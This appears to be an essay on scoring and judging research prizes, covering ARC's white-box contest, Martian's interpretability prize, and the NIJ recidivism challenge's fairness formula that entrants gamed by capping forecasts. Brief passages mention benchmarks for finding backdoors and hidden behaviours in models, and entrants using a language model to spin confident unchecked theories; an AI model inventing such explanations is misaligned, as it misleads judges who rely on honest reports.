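Scoring by formula also involves judgement. After sampling did so well, ARC made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. ARC announced the change, and it applies to everyone, but choosing the test this way lets the organisers' preferences influence the ranking.

They also have to decide what counts as cheating. Software counts the operations each entry performs, and ARC warned from the start that entrants could hack it. In July, marius_binner (2026), in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, pointed to a submission that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which is hard to explain by chance. An organiser replied that only the re-run on fresh networks would count for prizes. When Phase 1 closed, two entries at the top of the public leaderboard had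 scores far better than any published technique could explain. The final update removed both. According to jamesrahenry, there was no public explanation.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation outside the counting software. Automated checks look for violations, and a person reviews unresolved cases. Entrants may still include data files, but the sponsor has discretion to rule that a file isn't genuinely data, which could cost a team $50,000.

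### Martian's million-dollar prize

Martian has no leaderboard. In its announcement, Martian makes four complaints about interpretability, which it presents as what a reasonable sceptic could say:

- Much of the work isn't truly mechanistic. It finds patterns that fit the examples at hand but may not reflect what the model computes.
- Engineers rely on few of the resulting tools. Martian cites a finding by Google DeepMind that sparse autoencoders did worse at a safety task than a linear probe, which is a simple formula trained on a model's internal signals.
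- The successes are incomplete. The circuit for the names task in GPT-2 explains sentences built on one template but not how a model resolves pronouns in ordinary text.
- The methods don't scale. Analysing even a tiny model takes enormous effort, and most methods study one pass through a network, while a reasoning model's behaviour emerges over many.

A company made these claims about its own field to explain what it wants to fund. The second complaint is consistent with the AuditBench results, in which the best tool for finding hidden behaviours did not use the model's internals. The third complaint may be less damaging than it sounds, because researchers chose the names task for its simplicity.

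The money goes to grants for promising research and awards for finished work. Martian says it will base both on how much progress each paper could make on the four problems. It gives no weights, though a paper can do well on some problems and poorly on others. A linear probe is useful and works on large models but explains no mechanism, while the names circuit explains a mechanism but lacks those two strengths. Martian's summary also calls the first problem a lack of mechanism, while the full text calls it a failure to generalise. An explanation can be causally correct for one model and not carry over to any other, so a judge could mark it high or low depending on which version they followed.

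Martian's suggestions for new research contain a similar tension. It wants benchmarks that compare interpretability tools with the best simple alternatives, and it counts a tool as a success only if it beats them. It also wants mathematical work on what makes an explanation correct and when two explanations are the same, but a good definition may take years to improve any tool. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits for one small function. Their paper would lose any contest against a linear probe, but it shows why the field needs such definitions.

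### Why Martian chose code

Martian asks for work on models that write computer code. Programs have exact meanings, and researchers can run them, inspect each step and usually say whether the result is correct. Martian also considers coding the largest current industrial use of language models, so a better tool would have immediate customers. The company sees a deeper link between programming and interpretability too, because a programmer goes from a desired behaviour to code, while an interpretability researcher tries to go from a model's behaviour to the "program" inside it.

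But running a program only tests the program. Suppose a model writes a function that sorts a list, and a researcher claims that certain components of the model keep track of which variable holds the list. If the function passes all its tests, the researcher knows that the model produced correct code, but not whether those components track the variable. To test the claim, the researcher still needs an interchange intervention like those in the 2025 circuit contest, using signals from a program with a different variable. Code makes this easier because the researcher can calculate exactly what the changed program should be, but it doesn't provide the missing ground truth about the model.

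Martian's plan for benchmarks addresses part of this gap. Martian suggests testing methods on models with known mechanisms or planted secrets, and on practical tasks such as finding backdoors. It also asks for regression tests, which check that fixing one behaviour has not damaged others. If Martian funds such benchmarks, later prizes could rely less on its judges.

### Safeguards for discretionary prizes

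Judges' discretion let ARC pay for arguments that no formula could have covered in advance, and it leaves entrants no computed score to optimize automatically. Entrants can still mislead judges, for example by using a language model to build a confident theory around a lucky result, and a judge reading ten long write-ups may not notice. In its guidelines, ARC asks entrants to label guesswork, including unchecked explanations from a language model. Judges may skip a whole submission if they find doubtful claims stated as fact, so an entrant takes less risk by admitting they don't know why a method works than by inventing a reason.

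Entrants also need some idea of what the judges want. In 2022 ARC offered to read outlines and reply with one of several set answers, from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify". Its retroactive prizes also gave entrants four existing proposals as examples, with the amounts ARC thought they deserved, from $1,000 to $5,000. Martian's call describes its interests at much greater length but gives no such examples. Publishing a rubric doesn't remove all discretion. ARC Prize (2025) had one for its paper awards but kept the right to give more or fewer awards than announced.

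Published reasons would help both entrants and outsiders. For the contribution prize, ARC could state which idea it rewarded, which earlier method it used for comparison and how much of the improvement came from that idea. Because the winner's code will be public, others could then test the claim by removing the idea and running the code again. Reasons for rejecting the runners-up would be even more useful, though companies and researchers may not want the reasons for their own rejection published.

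Paying in stages limits the cost of a bad decision. ARC discovered in Phase 1 that its formula favoured sampling, and could change the networks before it offered the larger prizes. Martian's grants let researchers start work they couldn't otherwise afford, while its awards for finished work depend less on promises. A judge who has funded a project may be reluctant to admit that it failed, so different people should decide on the grants and the awards.

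Entrants can learn from one stage what the judges value only if the judges decide before entries for the next stage are due. When AIcrowd opened Phase 2, ARC had not yet chosen the Phase 1 contribution winner. Phase 2 write-ups are due on 24 October, and in early October entrants still had no example of a write-up that ARC considered good.

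## Combining measures in one formula, and the 2021 recidivism prize

ARC left its preference for mechanistic methods out of the White-Box contest's scoring formula and offered a separate prize for them. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, instead included racial fairness in a scoring formula. Researchers disagree about what fairness means, much as they do about explainability. White, Rief and colleagues (2025) report in *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* that scholars recognise up to six definitions of fairness.

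The contest used records of more than 25,000 Black and white people who left prison on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Entrants estimated each person's probability of a new arrest in the first, second and third year after release, in a separate round for each year. The official rules, NIJ's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, set prizes totalling $723,000. Most of the money rewarded accuracy, but each round also had two fairness prizes of $12,500, one for forecasts about men and one for forecasts about women. Each team submitted one set of forecasts per round, which competed for both the accuracy and the fairness prizes.

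### Accuracy times fairness

NIJ measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - A_i)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast probability for person $i$, and $A_i$ is 1 if that person had a new arrest and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 for someone with a new arrest adds 0.09 to the sum, and forecasting 0.5 for everyone gives a score of 0.25.

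For fairness, NIJ turned the probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts. A forecast of 0.5 or more flagged a person as likely to reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among the people who had no new arrest. NIJ calculated it separately for Black and white people and used the gap between the two rates as a penalty. White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, print the formula, which amounts to

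$$S = (1 - B)\,\bigl(1 - |\text{FPR}_{\text{Black}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{white}}|\bigr).$$

NIJ chose to measure false positives because a person wrongly labelled high-risk may face excessive supervision, which earlier research had linked to worse outcomes. In its rules, NIJ warns that its measures of accuracy and fairness may not be the best ones, but says that a competition needs a transparent measure.

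The formula also determines how much the gap counts relative to the Brier score. If $g$ is the gap, then $1 - S = B + (1 - B)\,g$. With a Brier score of about 0.19, one percentage point of gap lowers $S$ about as much as a 0.008 increase in the Brier score. The prize-winning Brier scores for men in the first round ranged only from 0.1900 to 0.1922, so a gap of 0.3 percentage points would lower $S$ by more than the difference between the best and worst of those scores.

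Both quantities depend on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. Motoki, Barbasa and Khongnawang (2022) warn in *Team MattMarifelSora* that any bias in who gets arrested carries over into the forecasts. That bias also affects the fairness score, because a "false positive" is only someone the police did not arrest.

### Forecasts that flag nobody

Suppose an entry has a Brier score of 0.190 and a gap of 0.05 between its two false positive rates (invented figures). Its fairness score is 0.81 × 0.95, or 0.770. The team then lowers every forecast of 0.5 or more to 0.4999. The forecasts become slightly less accurate, raising the Brier score to 0.192. But the entry now flags nobody, so both false positive rates are zero, the gap disappears and the fairness score rises to 0.808.

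In *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, Mohler and Porter (2021) tested this trick on NIJ's public data for the first year and compared it with several more sophisticated methods, such as training a model with a penalty for unequal forecasts. The table gives some results from Porter and Mohler's (2022) *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*, which also shows what would have happened with a cut-off of 0.3.

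| Method | FPR at 0.5, Black / white | Score at 0.5 | FPR at 0.3, Black / white | Score at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4.8% / 3.0% | 0.793 | 48.5% / 35.4% | 0.702 |
| Trained with a fairness penalty | 4.3% / 2.6% | 0.794 | 47.8% / 37.7% | 0.725 |
| Lower forecasts for flagged Black people only | 3.4% / 3.0% | 0.804 | 36.9% / 35.4% | 0.795 |
| Linear regression, capped below the cut-off | 0 / 0 | 0.808 | 0 / 0 | 0.798 |

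Capping did as well as or better than every other method. Capping forecasts at 0.5 reduced accuracy very little, because only 29.8% of people had a new arrest within a year and few forecasts were that high. The third method did almost as well, but it treats two people with the same record differently because of their race, which violates another common definition of fairness.

Mohler and Porter call the capped solution trivial and of no practical use. Parole officers in Georgia supervised 123 people on average, and NIJ had hoped for forecasts that would distinguish between people already classed as high-risk. Capping removes this information, since forecasts of 0.78 and 0.51 both become 0.4999.

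### What the entrants did

Porter and Mohler competed as team PASDA, capped their forecasts for women in every round, and came first, third and second for fairness. Their winning fairness score in the first round was 0.8446, exactly 1 minus their Brier score of 0.1554. NIJ's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results* lists at least six teams with more accurate forecasts for women in that round, and none of them reached the top five for fairness.

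PASDA did not cap its first-round forecasts for men. The forecasts had a gap of only 0.67 percentage points, but that lowered the score to 0.8032 and kept the team out of the top five, where the lowest score was 0.8064.

Circo and Wheeler (2022) describe the same approach in *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*. Their team, MCHawks, also tried building the fairness score into a model's training, but this worked no better than capping on new data. They explain that even a model that is fair on past data will show some gap on new people by chance, especially when it flags few of them.

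Chance mattered most for women. About 261 Black women in the first-round test data had no new arrest, so wrongly flagging one of them would have raised their false positive rate by 0.38 points. For an entry that had flagged nobody, this would have lowered the score by about 0.003, more than the difference between first and fourth place. (Circo and Wheeler's own example exaggerates the effect. They imagine ten flagged women of each race, of whom four white and two Black women have no new arrest, and call this a 20-point gap in false positive rates. But NIJ divided by all women without a new arrest, which would make the gap less than 0.1 points.)

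Capping also reduced accuracy, though Wheeler's *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions* estimates that it raised the team's Brier scores by only 0.001 to 0.002. Without capping, MCHawks would have come third or fourth among small teams in the first round. Instead, it took second and third place for fairness, which brought recognition on NIJ's website but no money.

The loophole did not decide every prize. Motoki and colleagues won the first-round fairness prize for men, to their surprise, with forecasts they had not tuned for fairness. They had not done so because most of the prizes were for accuracy and they assumed that one set of forecasts could not be best on both scores. TrueFit won the second-round fairness prize for men despite a penalty of about 0.006, because its forecasts were much more accurate than those of most rivals. Its forecasts for women were the most accurate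 in that round but missed the top five for fairness. They would have scored 0.8804 without a penalty, and the lowest score in the top five was 0.8742.

### NIJ's reading of the results

In its article on the results, NIJ noted that winners had much smaller penalties than other entrants and suggested that fairness had improved along with accuracy. The scores for women don't support this well, since several of the most accurate teams did poorly on fairness and two teams near the top had simply capped their forecasts. In their 2022 report, White and colleagues likewise suggest that the winners predicted women's arrests more fairly. They add that the low arrest rate among women probably helped, because NIJ used the same cut-off for both sexes.

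NIJ promised further work on the balance between fairness and accuracy, and in December 2021 it brought the winners together to discuss bias. In the 2025 synthesis, White and colleagues regret that the agency did not require the winners to discuss the importance of fairness in their reports. They treat all the winning entries as equally good because the differences in their scores had no practical meaning.

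### Possible repairs

Capped forecasts would still score well if the cut-off were lowered or scores were averaged over several cut-offs. Wheeler (2021), in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, wrote that 0.5 "does not make sense in practice", and Porter and Mohler suggest that a cut-off near 0.3 might have encouraged more new methods. But in their own results, capping also did at least as well as the alternatives at 0.3. Circo and Wheeler suggest averaging over several cut-offs. Over 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, ordinary linear regression would average 0.768, while forecasts capped just below 0.3 would score 0.798 at all three.

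Comparing false negative rates instead would not have closed the loophole either. An entry that flags nobody misses everyone with a new arrest in both groups, so both rates are 100% and the gap is still zero. Porter and Mohler do say they would have chosen another method under that rule, because so many of the people who had a new arrest fall below the cut-off.

Circo and Wheeler also propose replacing the product with a sum, $B + \lambda g$, and suggest a $\lambda$ of 0.1. NIJ's product behaves almost like a sum with a $\lambda$ of 0.81, so the benefit would come from the smaller weight. If capping raises the Brier score by 0.0015, it improves an entry's result under NIJ's formula once the gap exceeds about 0.2 percentage points, but under the proposed formula only once the gap exceeds 1.5 points. The smaller weight gives entrants less reason to cap, but it also reduces the penalty for real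 unfairness.

Another of their suggestions addresses the problem more directly. An agency can intensively supervise only a limited number of people, so it could set the cut-off so that it flags that many. If NIJ had required every entry to flag the same number of people, no team could have won by flagging nobody.

### A bias prize decided by judges

The US National Institutes of Health took a different approach in a contest for tools that detect and correct bias in medical algorithms. Its centre NCATS describes the contest in *Bias Detection Tools in Health Care Challenge*. The tools had to deal with predictive bias, which makes an algorithm's estimates differ from the truth, and social bias, which reflects unequal care. Entries were due on 1 March 2023 and went through a technical evaluation that month. Federal judges assessed them in March and April.

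A judge can ask how a tool closed a gap and reject one that did so by flagging no patients. But judging leaves outsiders less to check. NCATS's page names a winner, InterFair, and eight other teams, but gives no scores. NIJ published its formula and data, so Mohler and Porter could demonstrate a flaw in the formula with a few simple models.

### Five rules applied to three explanations

Organisers who score explainability on several measures face the same choice. In the invented loan example, explanation A was a table of weights, B a short list of rules and C a fluent paragraph. With ratings divided by 5, their scores were:

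| Explanation | Faithfulness | Prediction | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Here is what five combination rules make of them:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.717 | 0.763 | 0.660 | B |
| Product of the three | 0.342 | 0.443 | 0.261 | B |
| 60% faithfulness, 20% each for the others | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.596 | A |
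| 60% rating, 20% each for the others | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.756 | C |
| At least 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.6 for prediction, then the highest rating | 0.60 | 0.72 | Excluded | B |

Any of the three can win, although nothing about the explanations has changed.

A weighted sum makes sense if the organiser can say how much of one measure is worth giving up for another. A bank might know, for example, what it costs when staff misjudge a decision and what it costs when applicants complain. Equal weights, which CMS used for the proposals in its fraud contest, need the same justification, because they also determine how much of one measure makes up for a loss in another.

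The scale of each measure also affects that rate. If the lowest possible rating is 1, an organiser might subtract 1 from each rating and divide by 4, instead of just dividing by 5. With a weight of 55% on the rating and 22.5% on each of the other measures, B wins by 0.749 to 0.738 when the organiser just divides by 5, but C wins by 0.724 to 0.711 when the organiser subtracts 1 and divides by 4.

Multiplying the measures avoids part of this problem, since dividing every rating by 10 instead of 5 would halve all the totals and leave the order unchanged. It suits measures that are all essential, because an entry with a zero on any of them scores zero overall. It also suits quantities that naturally multiply, such as how often doctors open a display and how much it helps them each time. But NIJ's two factors were both close to 1 for any serious entry, so neither came close to reducing its total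 to zero.

Minimum scores are easiest to defend when an organiser can name a level below which an explanation would do harm. A regulator could refuse to reward any explanation that is wrong about the model in more than 30% of tests, however much people like it. This prevents C from making up for poor faithfulness with good prose. However, the winner can depend on the exact minimum. If the organisers raised the minimum for faithfulness from 0.7 to 0.8, B would drop out and A would win. Two nearly identical entries can also end up on opposite sides of the line.

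### Separate awards

The organisers could also give a separate award for each measure. A would win for faithfulness, B for prediction and C for its rating, and nobody would have to decide how to weigh faithfulness against how pleasant an explanation is. Circo and Wheeler likewise suggest judging fairness entirely separately from accuracy.

Separate awards still need minimum scores on other measures. Otherwise, an entry that flags nobody would win a prize for the smallest gap in false positive rates, and a printout of all the model's weights could win a prize for faithfulness alone. Separate awards also work only if teams can submit a different entry for each one, which NIJ did not allow. A sponsor who plans to use just one winning explanation still has to choose among the winners.

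### Testing a formula on trivial entries

Before opening a contest, organisers can test a scoring formula on entries they already know are useless. This would have taken an afternoon for NIJ's formula. The first two rows below follow from the 29.8% arrest rate in the public data, and the others are Mohler and Porter's results.

| Entry | Brier score | Gap | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 |
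| 29.8% for everyone | 0.209 | 0 | 0.791 |
| Logistic regression | 0.192 | 0.025 | 0.787 |
| Linear regression | 0.192 | 0.018 | 0.793 |
| Linear regression, capped | 0.192 | 0 | 0.808 |

An entry that gives everyone the same forecast scores about as well as two real models. After NIJ had awarded the prizes, White and colleagues calculated similar baselines for the 2022 report and noticed that the baselines received no penalty, because every forecast was below 0.5.

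The loan contest needs the same test. Suppose someone enters a fourth explanation, D, that reads "The bank approves every application, whatever the details." Readers who believe it predict 60% of the decisions correctly, because the model approves 60% of applicants. D scores 0.80 on the faithfulness test if 80% of the test's changes to applications leave the decision unchanged. Judges who cannot query the model might give D 3 out of 5 because it is so clear.

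D would then beat C under equal weights (0.667 to 0.660) and under the product (0.288 to 0.261). It would also meet both minimum scores, which C does not. The organisers could fix this by requiring that readers do better with an explanation than without one, and by testing faithfulness equally on changes that reverse the decision and changes that don't.

They should then ask a few people who had no part in writing the formula to get the highest score they can by any means, since the organisers may not think of every trick. Varying the weights is also useful. In the loan example, C wins if the rating carries 60% of the weight and B wins if it carries 55%, so the organisers would need a reason for choosing one figure over the other. If they have none, they can switch to separate awards before anyone enters.
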